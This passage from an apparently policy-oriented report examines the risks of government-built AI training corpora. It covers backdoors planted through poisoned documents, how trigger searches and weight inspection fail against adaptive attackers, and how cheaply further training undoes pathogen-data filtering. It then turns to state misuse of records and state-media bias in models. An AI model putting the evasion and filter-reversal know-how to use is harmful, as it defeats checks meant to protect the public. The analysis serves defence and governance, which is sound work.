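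The last route is the reuse of web collections that someone else has filtered. Governments short of text in their own language will be tempted to add a large one, and they would inherit any poison it contains. Graf and colleagues suspect that smaller languages are more exposed, because the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of what is available. Even the few websites that GPT-NL's builders checked by hand may carry some risk, because the builders were checking licences, and a properly licensed site can still have a comment section where an attacker could post.

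### Using known sources to limit the damage

A short list of known sources makes an audit much faster. Suppose 95 million of the 100 million documents come from courts, parliament and other places where the public can't add text, and 5 million come from open submissions. If all 250 poisoned documents are among the submissions, reviewers need to read only about 60,000 submissions for a 95% chance of finding one. That would take 2,000 hours instead of 40,000. This effort would be wasted if the attacker used a contractor to poison the other sources, so a sensible audit would also sample those, but more lightly.

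Curators can also treat some parts of a document differently from others. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to spot additions. The same methods could work for council papers if councils labelled residents' letters separately from the minutes. But removing all the letters would remove much of what ordinary people have told their governments, and leave the model trained mainly on officials' writing.

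Frozen copies are useful once a curator has checked the documents. If every developer trains on the same signed version, nobody can secretly change the documents between the check and the training run. If the corpus already contains poison when it is frozen, the frozen copy preserves both the poison and the evidence of it.

Quotas limit how much any one source can contribute. Because a backdoor may need only a fixed number of documents, the quota has to be a fixed number too, rather than a percentage of the corpus. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a limit of 0.1% per contributor would allow each one to supply 100,000, which is 400 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. With a limit of 20 documents each, an attacker would need 13 contributors to reach 250. That is difficult if contributors have to prove who they are, but easy if they only need an email address. A quota of 20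 would be far too low for a national court, so official bodies need other controls, such as signatures on what they deliver.

Percentage limits are still useful because general damage and the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted depend on the share of bad data. A good rule would set both limits.

These measures don't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. If filters and reviewers remove 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 of them in the corpus has to plant 2,500, which increases the risk of being noticed.

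### Testing the finished model

Ordinary tests of ability don't catch poisoned data. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

A checker can search for triggers instead. To test this, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors for *ToxScreen*. The checker had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but didn't have the trigger or the training data. Three automatic search methods never found a trigger. They tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

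A simpler method did better. It tried about 24,000 candidate triggers one at a time and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But Hughes and colleagues had put that trigger on the list, so the test shows that a checker would recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens. A ministry that kept its corpus could improve its odds by trying rare phrases from it first.

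No method in the study reliably found every backdoor. Some poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, so a checker who notices this has reason to investigate even without finding the trigger.

Examining a model's weights directly can reveal ordinary backdoors, but attackers can adapt to evade it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. Against an attacker who had adapted to the method, the score was 0 of 16. The models were small. The method needs no training data, so it is still an easy check to run, but a clean result can't rule out a competent attacker.

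Operators can also limit what a backdoor can do. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, because a hidden command has to run on a computer before it does harm. The operator can give the agent few permissions, run it in an isolated environment, and require a person to approve risky actions. These precautions work whatever the trigger is, but they don't protect someone who asks a chatbot for advice and gets a slanted answer. They also depend on the operator, and a government that releases a model's weights can't choose who runs the model.

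### What curation improves

Attackers probably have fewer ways to insert text into a curated corpus than into a web crawl, and anyone who does so is easier to identify. An anonymous stranger can post on thousands of websites in a night, but getting text into court rulings or a national archive takes a break-in, an accomplice or a real lawsuit. Curation does little to stop a patient insider, and it doesn't stop a government from slanting the corpus itself.

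It may also create a false sense of security. Developers are likely to filter a government's corpus less than they would a web crawl, and to repeat it more often in training. Repeating high-risk collections less often, as GPT-NL's team does, is sensible, but it means that any poison in a trusted collection is repeated more. It isn't clear whether training on 50 poisoned documents five times each would have the same effect as training on 250 once each.

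A frozen corpus and a record of sources help most clearly after something has gone wrong. Suppose a hospital reports that a ministry's model gives dangerous advice whenever a certain phrase appears in a question. If the ministry had trained the model on an undocumented web crawl, it might never find out why. With the corpus and source records, it can search for the phrase, find that most of the documents containing it came from one contractor, and remove everything that contractor supplied. It can then retrain the model and warn other developers who used the same version of the corpus. The released weights will stay in circulation, but anyone who runs them can at least block the phrase.

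## What if the data teach dangerous capabilities?

A corpus can be free of poisoned data and personal data and still be dangerous. For example, a file from a public laboratory might have 20,000 rows, each pairing a variant of a virus with a measurement of how it behaved in an experiment. Vaccine researchers need files like this, but a model trained on enough of them might also learn to predict which changes would make a virus more harmful.

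### Why confidentiality tests miss the danger

Disclosure control protects the people in the data. The virus file describes no person or firm, so a statistical agency would have no reason to withhold it. The people the file endangers can't opt out, because it contains no records about them.

Some statistical methods protect individual records, but the hazard in the virus file is the pattern across thousands of records. An output checker considers a figure safer when it averages that many records. Differential privacy has the same limitation, because it lets a model learn what many records have in common. With enough rows, a model could learn the dangerous pattern while revealing almost nothing about any single variant.

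Careful curation can increase the danger, because correcting errors, labelling columns and merging results from several laboratories make the data more useful to someone planning an attack as well as to vaccine researchers.

Developers can train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but not models trained on DNA or proteins, because those models have no information about the user's intent. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that safety must therefore depend mostly on outside controls, such as limits on access and training data.

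### Five levels of control

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for controlling such data. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern | Anyone | None required |
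| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access | Logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that threaten animals behave | Users who have proved their identity | Hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people behave | Users with approval for a particular use | A trusted research environment |
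| 4 | What could make a virus worse than its natural form | Users who have passed advance screening | A trusted research environment with the closest monitoring |

Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data. The plan also applies only to newly created data. It would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

Some of the controls come from cybersecurity. For example, a data provider could plant decoys, which are fake records that no legitimate user should need, and treat any access to them as a warning. However, a researcher could accidentally train a model on these fake records.

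Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, because NIH has often overseen research that it also pays for. They also want the rules to cover private companies, since many existing US rules bind only scientists with government grants.

Under this plan, the scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would examine the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right to appeal address complaints about NIH's committees for genetic data, which can take months to decide and whose decisions are hard or impossible to appeal.

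The difficult part is writing rules that different committees would apply in the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for relying on scientists' judgement of whether a danger is "reasonably anticipated", but their own draft levels use the same phrase. They leave most of the work to the Board, which they expect to replace the phrase with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

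Datasets can also be more dangerous combined than separate, just as two harmless totals can together reveal one person's income. A committee that classifies one project at a time could easily miss this risk. The plan includes monitoring for users who request unusual combinations, but a provider would see only the requests that it or its partners receive.

### A second check on outputs

Output checkers in trusted research environments already do a privacy check, to see whether a result exposes someone in the data. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would add a biosecurity check, to see whether a result could help someone cause harm, for instance because it contains a dangerous genetic sequence or instructions for an experiment.

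Suppose a researcher wants to export a chart of how well a vaccine candidate worked against 40 variants. It contains no personal data, so the privacy checker would approve it immediately. The biosecurity checker would need to know some virology to judge whether the chart shows which variants escape the vaccine. If it does, the researcher might have to publish only the average. For genetic sequences, software can do part of the checking by comparing each one with a list of controlled sequences, as companies that make DNA to order already do.

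Neither method works on model weights. The plan would therefore ban the export of raw weights for models trained on the most hazardous data, much as NIH restricts generative models trained on controlled genomes. Checkers would still have to assess models trained on less hazardous data, and they would need a test that can rule out harm. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) call for such tests in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and explain why ordinary accuracy scores may mislead. Unlike a vaccine developer, who needs reliable results, someone trying to cause harm can tolerate many failures, so a model with a poor average score might still be dangerous.

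Privacy checkers can at least count how many people an attack identifies. Biosecurity checkers have no comparable unit yet.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some developers have removed hazardous data before training. Evo 2, a model with up to 40 billion weights, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the model's scores then did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses worked in laboratory tests. BioNews reports that when users asked the model for the DNA of viruses that infect people, it produced only random sequences. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also removed viral data, and their model became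 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses.

But anyone can retrain an open model. Black and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people, then tested whether it could predict one medically important property of a virus it had never seen. It reached an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, while the original model had done no better than chance. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so the retrained model gave a potential attacker nothing new on this task. It might still help an attacker on other tasks, since one general model can serve many purposes.

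That experiment couldn't show how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, because nobody had trained an unfiltered version. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison by training protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

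The filter reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results. Without the filter, the correlation for viral proteins was 0.196 higher in the largest model than in the smallest. With the filter, it was only 0.071 higher, a gain nearly two-thirds smaller. For other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 with or without the filter.

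These averages hide large differences between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, and in the mutation test some families showed almost no loss. A regulator who looked only at the average could wrongly think that the filter had covered a particular virus.

Further training on the data the filter had removed restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Training that model from scratch would take about 5,700 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Undoing the filter took at most 24 exaFLOPs, or about 0.4% as much.

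The $80 covers only computing, since the data were public and the team didn't count the cost of finding them. Filtering does little more than add a small expense for an attacker who can download the missing data. If access to the data is controlled, the attacker has to steal or recreate them, which could be far harder. Filtering a model and controlling the data work much better together than either does alone.

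### Filtering text

Language models learn about biology from papers, textbooks and web pages, where hazardous passages are mixed with harmless ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether a filter could separate the two. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. For safety, they measured knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

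The *Deep Ignorance* filter began with a list of about 6,000 terms. Its strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. According to EleutherAI's blog post about the project, the whole pipeline screened over 400 million documents. At a rate of 8.42%, the filter would remove about 34 million of 400 million documents.

Many of the documents the list flags would be harmless. In the last stage of training, it flagged 9.36% of documents, and a small language model that checked them cleared almost half. Even so, the strict filter caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

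The filter also withstood tampering through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. But Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of such a run at about $50, so it is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

A filtered model can also use hazardous text that someone puts in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models did well. A government could make use of this weakness by publishing the weights of a filtered model and keeping the hazardous documents in a trusted research environment, where approved scientists would give them to the model as needed. The public would get a capable model, and vaccine researchers would still have the knowledge they need.

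Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction because the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored not far above guessing, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would work on a much stronger model.

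A filter that does well in a trial can fail on real training data. In one trial, a large model following written instructions was the best classifier at recognising hazardous documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. The trial documents were machine-written and may have been too different from real web pages. A public body should therefore test a filter on its own documents, preferably by training a small model on the documents left after filtering.

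### Why hacking is harder to filter

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion weights, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore took away 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth.

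This is likely because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug has learned much of what it needs to exploit one, and no developer would remove all the code from a training corpus. Viral proteins have less in common with other data, so other data are a poorer substitute for them.

According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that extended the limits of hacking ability. By that standard the filter worked. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten the 85.7% that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored on the same test. The filtered Kimi did not, though it is still a very capable hacking tool.

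Generalisation is the most serious objection to controlling data, because a restriction achieves little if models can learn the same capabilities from harmless data. The evidence from biology is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, the models got worse mainly on those families, which suggests that data about other viruses were a poor substitute. But further training on harmless laboratory results closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap on one set of virus tests and 33% on another. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found signs that Evo 2 had learned something relevant to dangerous viruses from the data its developers allowed.

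Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models became good enough at generalising. They place the tightest controls on laboratory measurements of what viruses do because they assume that genetic sequences alone reveal much less. Some models already predict useful properties of viruses from sequences alone, so this assumption may not last.

### Public data, lost research and other countries

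A more obvious objection is that the data are already public. Black and colleagues used published genomes, and people would keep their copies under any new rule, so the proposed levels apply only to new data. Their value depends on whether future experiments are more informative than past ones, which seems likely as laboratories automate their measurements. Producing such data takes equipment and skill, while anyone can rent computing power. The controls would leave today's risk roughly unchanged but might slow its growth.

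The harm to science is a stronger objection to restricting these data. Models that know little about viruses are also worse at helping to design vaccines, and a delay of a few months matters most at the start of an outbreak, before anyone has declared it serious enough to lift the restrictions. Small laboratories would suffer most, because secure facilities with enough computing power for AI are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared facility.

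The experiments offer some support for keeping restrictions narrow. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' mid-sized models, removing 0.11% of the training entries had 63% as much effect on viral proteins as removing 4.8%. A regulator could get much of the benefit by restricting a small fraction of the data, but applying that ratio elsewhere is risky because one virus family dominates.

Other countries could also publish what one country restricts. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their plan can work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts a similar one. There are a few signs of shared concern. Moonshot filtered its model voluntarily, and in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, as InternetUA reports. But an export ban would protect other countries only from the technology it covers, and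 the government that imposed it could still use that technology itself.

Secrecy can create mistrust too. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing these models, points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do if a state controls its training data. A government that restricts pathogen data for good reasons may look to its rivals as though it is building a weapon. Publishing the rules, the number of approved projects and their purposes would help, and wouldn't require publishing the data.

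### What state programmes do about hazardous data

The virus file could comply with all of the Genesis Mission's rules on classification, privacy and export control. It isn't classified, it contains no personal data, and American export rules generally exempt published research. The mission does not seem to have published a scheme for grading unclassified data by what they could teach a model. Such a scheme is more urgent now that the mission has a biomedical arm and plans to release some of its models' weights.

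Britain has a similar gap, because the virus file could have all the documentation recommended in the British guidelines on AI-ready datasets. The European health data regulation bans developing weapons, but the ban would be hard to enforce against someone who downloads a finished model.

Governments have more experience with nuclear weapons. Since 1946, American law has treated information about their design as secret from the moment it is created, so officials are used to judging technical material by its content. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, has already applied this expertise to AI by working with Anthropic on a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic generated hundreds of test questions and ran them through the classifier, and the agency checked the results. This process didn't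 require the agency to share classified information or Anthropic to share its users' conversations.

The same arrangement might work for screening a training corpus. A ministry could run a classifier over its documents, and experts with security clearance could check a sample of the decisions without explaining their reasons. The ministry would still have to decide what to publish about the documents it removed. Public entries for removed documents make sense for withdrawn court rulings, but for hazardous documents they would help people find the material. The ministry could instead publish the number of removals and restrict access to the list. Companies rarely publish even that much. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model, but a researcher told Fortune (2025) that such firms reveal very little about how they do this.

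## What limits the government's own use of the data?

The controls described so far mostly restrain outsiders. But a government that assembles a corpus also employs police, tax inspectors and immigration officers, who could use the data against the people it describes, and it has an interest in how a model describes its policies. Official statistics have protections against both risks. The law bars officials from using people's answers against them, and professional independence lets statisticians decide what to publish.

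### The wall around official statistics

In the US, Title 13 of the federal code lets the Census Bureau use people's answers only for statistical purposes and bars it from letting the FBI or an immigration officer look up what someone wrote. A 2018 law on statistical confidentiality gives similar protection to data that other agencies collect under a pledge to use them only for statistics. It forbids using "data in identifiable form" for law enforcement, or for anything else that affects a particular person's rights or benefits, unless the person consents.

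The EU's 2009 regulation on statistics has much the same rule. British law is weaker, because it makes unauthorised disclosure a crime but allows disclosure for a criminal investigation. The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, say that data about individuals should serve statistical purposes only, but no court enforces them. Data can normally move into a statistical agency but not out to other parts of government. The agency can use tax records to produce statistics, for example, but the tax office can't ask for survey answers in return.

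American protections for census data failed in the Second World War, when the army was moving Japanese Americans from the West Coast to inland camps. According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, the Census Bureau gave officials block-by-block figures showing which neighbourhoods Japanese Americans lived in. In August 1943 the Treasury also asked for a list of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau had collected the answers under a pledge of confidentiality but handed over the list within seven days, according to Fordham University, where one of the historians who uncovered the request worked. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the list had 79 names and was for an investigation into threats against the president. The Bureau apologised in 2000 for sharing the neighbourhood figures, and the historians confirmed in 2007 that it had also shared names.

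Handing over the names was legal because Congress had loosened the rules in a wartime act. Lawmakers can therefore remove a legal protection when people most need it. The neighbourhood figures are more relevant to AI. They were an ordinary statistical product, a table of residents by block that named nobody, yet they helped the government find people.

### How a model gets past the wall

Suppose a statistical agency surveys people about undeclared work and trains a model on the answers to estimate how common it is. The model takes a person's age, trade, hours and rent, and estimates the probability that they work undeclared. An enforcement office then runs the model on its own records of a million workers. If 20,000 of them work undeclared, and the model flags 60% of those and 5% of everyone else, the office gets a list of 12,000 people who work undeclared and 49,000 who don't.

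No survey record has left the agency, and the list may include people who refused to take part in the survey. The 2018 American law probably doesn't prevent this, because it protects data in identifiable form, and a model that has passed a good disclosure check arguably isn't in that form. Differential privacy doesn't prevent it either, because it leaves shared patterns intact. Respondents who were promised that their answers would be used only for statistics might still feel cheated.

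Governments have long used statistics to direct enforcement, and it would be odd to stop them. If a published table shows that undeclared work is common in construction, inspectors will visit building sites. But the model scores each builder instead of giving one figure for all of them, which makes it much easier to act against individuals.

Most records that governments want to train on lack even the protection given to statistical data, because hospitals, tax offices and border posts collected them to make decisions about individuals. Europe's GDPR restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, but it generally treats research as compatible with the original purpose, and governments can legislate for exceptions. The terms of use for Denmark's life2vec forbid using it to judge specific individuals, but a future government could presumably change those terms more easily than a law.

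### Foresight and the promise about Covid

Foresight is England's closest equivalent to life2vec. Researchers from two London universities trained it to predict the next event in a patient's medical history. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data covering more than 10 billion events for about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers worked in NHS England's secure data environment, and the model stayed there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided computing power but could not see the data or the model.

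The project trained an AI model partly on records from general practitioners (GPs) that NHS England had collected for Covid-19 purposes only. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they hadn't known about the training. The RCGP said a joint committee of GPs had called for a pause and wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator. NHS England paused the project in mid-2025.

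The campaign group medConfidential then complained to the regulator. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) alleges that Foresight was missing from the public register of data uses and never went to NHS England's independent advisory group on data, or to the panel of doctors that is supposed to review uses of GP data. Instead, the complaint says, a board run by the charity Health Data Research UK approved Foresight as part of a broad Covid project dating from 2020. This is one side's account, and NHS England's page describes "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public. But medConfidential cites official minutes from June 2025, in which NHS England ended approval through the board. When the advisory group reviewed the board's other approved projects that were waiting to start, it did not support most of them.

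The public still doesn't know whether Foresight broke the law. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record only that the advisory group received a spoken update in a confidential session. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it. The regulator does not seem to have published a ruling. The researchers released a preprint in August 2026. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the researchers had not asked for any results to be cleared before the pause, and the project has not since been submitted for approval.

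Nobody seems to have alleged that Foresight leaked a patient's record. The secure environment worked as intended, but its controls were not a means of deciding whether the project should have been allowed in it.

Ministers have since widened the permitted purposes. Directions issued in February 2026 open the Covid-only GP data to other research, according to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. NHS England's *GP data for consented research service* calls this "a new purpose" for existing data and limits it to studies whose participants have agreed to take part, or would have wished to if they had the capacity to decide. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* describes the change as formally tearing up a promise. That seems harsh for research on volunteers, and the directions wouldn't obviously allow another Foresight. But they show that a minister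 can change the permitted uses of data long after people have provided them.

### Faces from South Korea's border

Unlike patients in England, who can at least try to opt out of some uses of their records, travellers at an airport can't refuse to show their faces. From 2019, South Korea's justice ministry passed facial images from immigration checks to its science ministry, along with each traveller's nationality, gender and age. The science ministry passed them on to private companies that were developing a system to identify and track people, according to Daum's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process*. The two ministries had agreed the project between themselves, and most travellers had no way to find out about it until a member of parliament obtained the documents in October 2021.

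The project ended that December, and the data were destroyed in March 2022. Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* reports that 24 companies had received data without the travellers' consent. People whose images might have been used took the case to the Constitutional Court, which dismissed it unanimously in February 2026. The court reasoned that there was nothing left to protect because the project was over, the images no longer existed and the ministry had no plans to repeat it. It therefore never ruled on whether the government had been entitled to use the data this way.

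Publicity stopped the project, and the court's decision set no rule for the next ministry to follow. Destroying the images didn't by itself remove what any software had learned from them.

The country's privacy regulator has been tougher on companies. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes a January 2025 decision about Kakao Pay, a payment app that had sent 40 million users' data to the Chinese company Alipay. Alipay had used the data to build a scoring model without the users' consent. The regulator imposed fines of 8.3 billion won and ordered the model destroyed.

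### Pooling records in the United States

In March 2025 President Trump signed an order on "eliminating information silos". A White House fact sheet says that agency heads must give federal officials prompt access to unclassified records, share and consolidate them between agencies, and obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim is to find waste and fraud, not to train AI. But Unbreaking's *Data Security*, a timeline of these events, notes that a month earlier Larry Ellison, the founder of the database company Oracle, had called for the government to unify its databases for AI training.

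Pooling data has real advantages, since a government that can't compare its records may keep paying pensions to people who have died. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance* (2025), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venzke accepts that sharing can bring benefits but warns of surveillance, misuse and security breaches. The extent of the pooling is unclear. The Intercept's *Trump Wants to Put You in a Massive, Secret Government Database* (2026) describes a lawsuit to find out more, and reports of a central database that includes immigration data and Social Security numbers.

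Courts have ruled differently on different records. In November 2025 a judge barred the tax service from giving taxpayers' information to the Department of Homeland Security unless it strictly followed the law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* records that the government then told the immigration service to restrict the data it had already received, and eventually to return or destroy them. The government appealed in January 2026. In April, Unbreaking's *Briefing* (2026) reported that federal courts had allowed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit, to use sensitive Social Security data. Another judge found that two departments had given access to people linked to DOGE in a way "inconsistent" with privacy law. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026)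 explains that the case would depend on whether those people counted as the departments' own employees.

These cases all concern who may see which records. That is a sensible question for a database, and a judge was able to have the tax data restricted on that basis. But if the immigration service had already trained a model on the data, it would still have had the model after returning the files. There is no public evidence that it trained one.

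### Who decides what goes in

Professional independence protects the public from a government that wants to shape official statistics. Under the EU's statistics regulation, statisticians decide which sources and methods to use, and what to publish and when, free from political pressure. So a minister can fund a poverty survey but can't drop a question that makes the government look bad or delay the results until after an election.

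Statistical agencies' independence can also fail. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and the 2026 ban on noise in census statistics was a decision about methods made above the Census Bureau. People noticed both because official statistics such as the jobs report have a known release date and a known producer, but a slanted training corpus might go unnoticed for years.

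State control of the press can also affect models without anyone intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how this happens. In one, they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages that matched about 730,000 Chinese news articles the state had scripted or promoted. Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so blocking official sites would miss most of them.

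The second study gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of this material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests they had trained on the material.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on other Chinese news or ordinary Chinese web text also shifted its answers in that direction, but less.

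The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. In a test of GPT-3.5, nine people who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time. The pattern was similar for questions that real users had asked.

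The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free. The paper tested old models, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reran the main tests on current ones. He found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, and higher rates of memorised state phrases than in the original tests.

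The comparison between countries can't prove that state media are the cause, since people who write in Chinese may differ from people who write in English for other reasons. The Llama experiment shows causation, but in a small model trained on little other Chinese text. Together, the studies are good evidence that a government can influence models it neither owns nor regulates.

China also regulates training data directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and to use lawful sources of training data. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should reject a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. People then check at least 4,000 random items from the corpus, and 96% must pass. This sampling is ordinary quality control, but the definition of a fault includes the state's political interests, so text that incites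 people to overthrow the socialist system fails. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also built a corpus of "mainstream values" for developers.

### Why every curator has to select

Projects in democracies also select their data, mostly for milder reasons. GPT-NL's licence rules, for example, left its public corpus dominated by official documents, because these were easier to obtain lawfully than novels or newspapers. Nobody planned this, but a model trained on the corpus would learn a lot about how officials see the world.

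Some selection is openly political. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers tried to filter out Russian state propaganda. They blocked websites known for disinformation in any language and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law suppresses other opinions on these topics, so most of what remains online reflects the state's position rather than what Russians think. This is reasonable, although a topic filter may also remove writing by Russian exiles who disagree with the state. The important difference from the Chinese rules is that the developers published their reasons, and anyone who disagrees can use another model.

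If a curator does not select sources, the data will favour whoever puts the most text online for free. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched a large web corpus for pages from state-owned or state-influenced media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, outlets whose editorial line the state controls supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent jump came from independent outlets blocking the crawlers that collect training data. The comparison applies 2025 judgements about each outlet to earlier years, but with judgements from 2022 the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

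This may not matter much in English, where state media make up only about 0.2% of all pages. It matters more in small languages. In Uyghur, 17.8% of all pages came from state media, and 58.5% of those came from controlled outlets, so about one page in ten presented a government's position. A public corpus of independent Uyghur writing would also be a selection, but a much better one than the web provides.

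It would therefore be more useful to keep ministers out of individual decisions about a public corpus, as statistical agencies do, than to demand that the corpus be neutral. A minister could decide to fund a corpus of modern Dutch, and a curator with a fixed term and published criteria could choose which newspapers to include. GPT-NL comes fairly close to this arrangement, since a research organisation built it with a ministry's money. By contrast, Britain's National Data Library answers to an official inside a government department, and the Genesis Mission answers to the US energy secretary. Such oversight may be harmless for weather data and plasma readings, but it would be a weak arrangement for a national corpus of history or news.

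### Making purpose limits follow the model

The most direct way to repair the legal wall is to extend it to models. A law could treat any model trained on protected records as if it were those records. Officials who may not use survey answers to make decisions about individuals could not use the model for that either. The NIH's rule on generative models trained on genomes already works roughly like this for researchers. The law would also have to cover fine-tuned copies and new models trained on the original model's outputs, or an agency could easily evade it.

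Such a law could control a government fairly well, because officials have to justify their decisions in court, but it can't control strangers who download published weights. If an agency had to record which models contributed to each decision, the 49,000 people wrongly flagged for undeclared work would have something to challenge. A court could then order the agency to delete the model, as the Korean regulator ordered Alipay to do.

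Independent boards are only useful if projects can't bypass them. England had an advisory group, but medConfidential's complaint is essentially that Foresight never reached it. A secure environment could prevent this by blocking any large training run that lacks the board's approval number. Boards may soon matter more in England because the government plans to move decisions about access to NHS data to national and regional bodies, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026). This would spare researchers from negotiating with every practice and hospital. But objections from GPs, who are legally responsible for their patients' records, stopped Foresight, and a single national decision could weaken that check.

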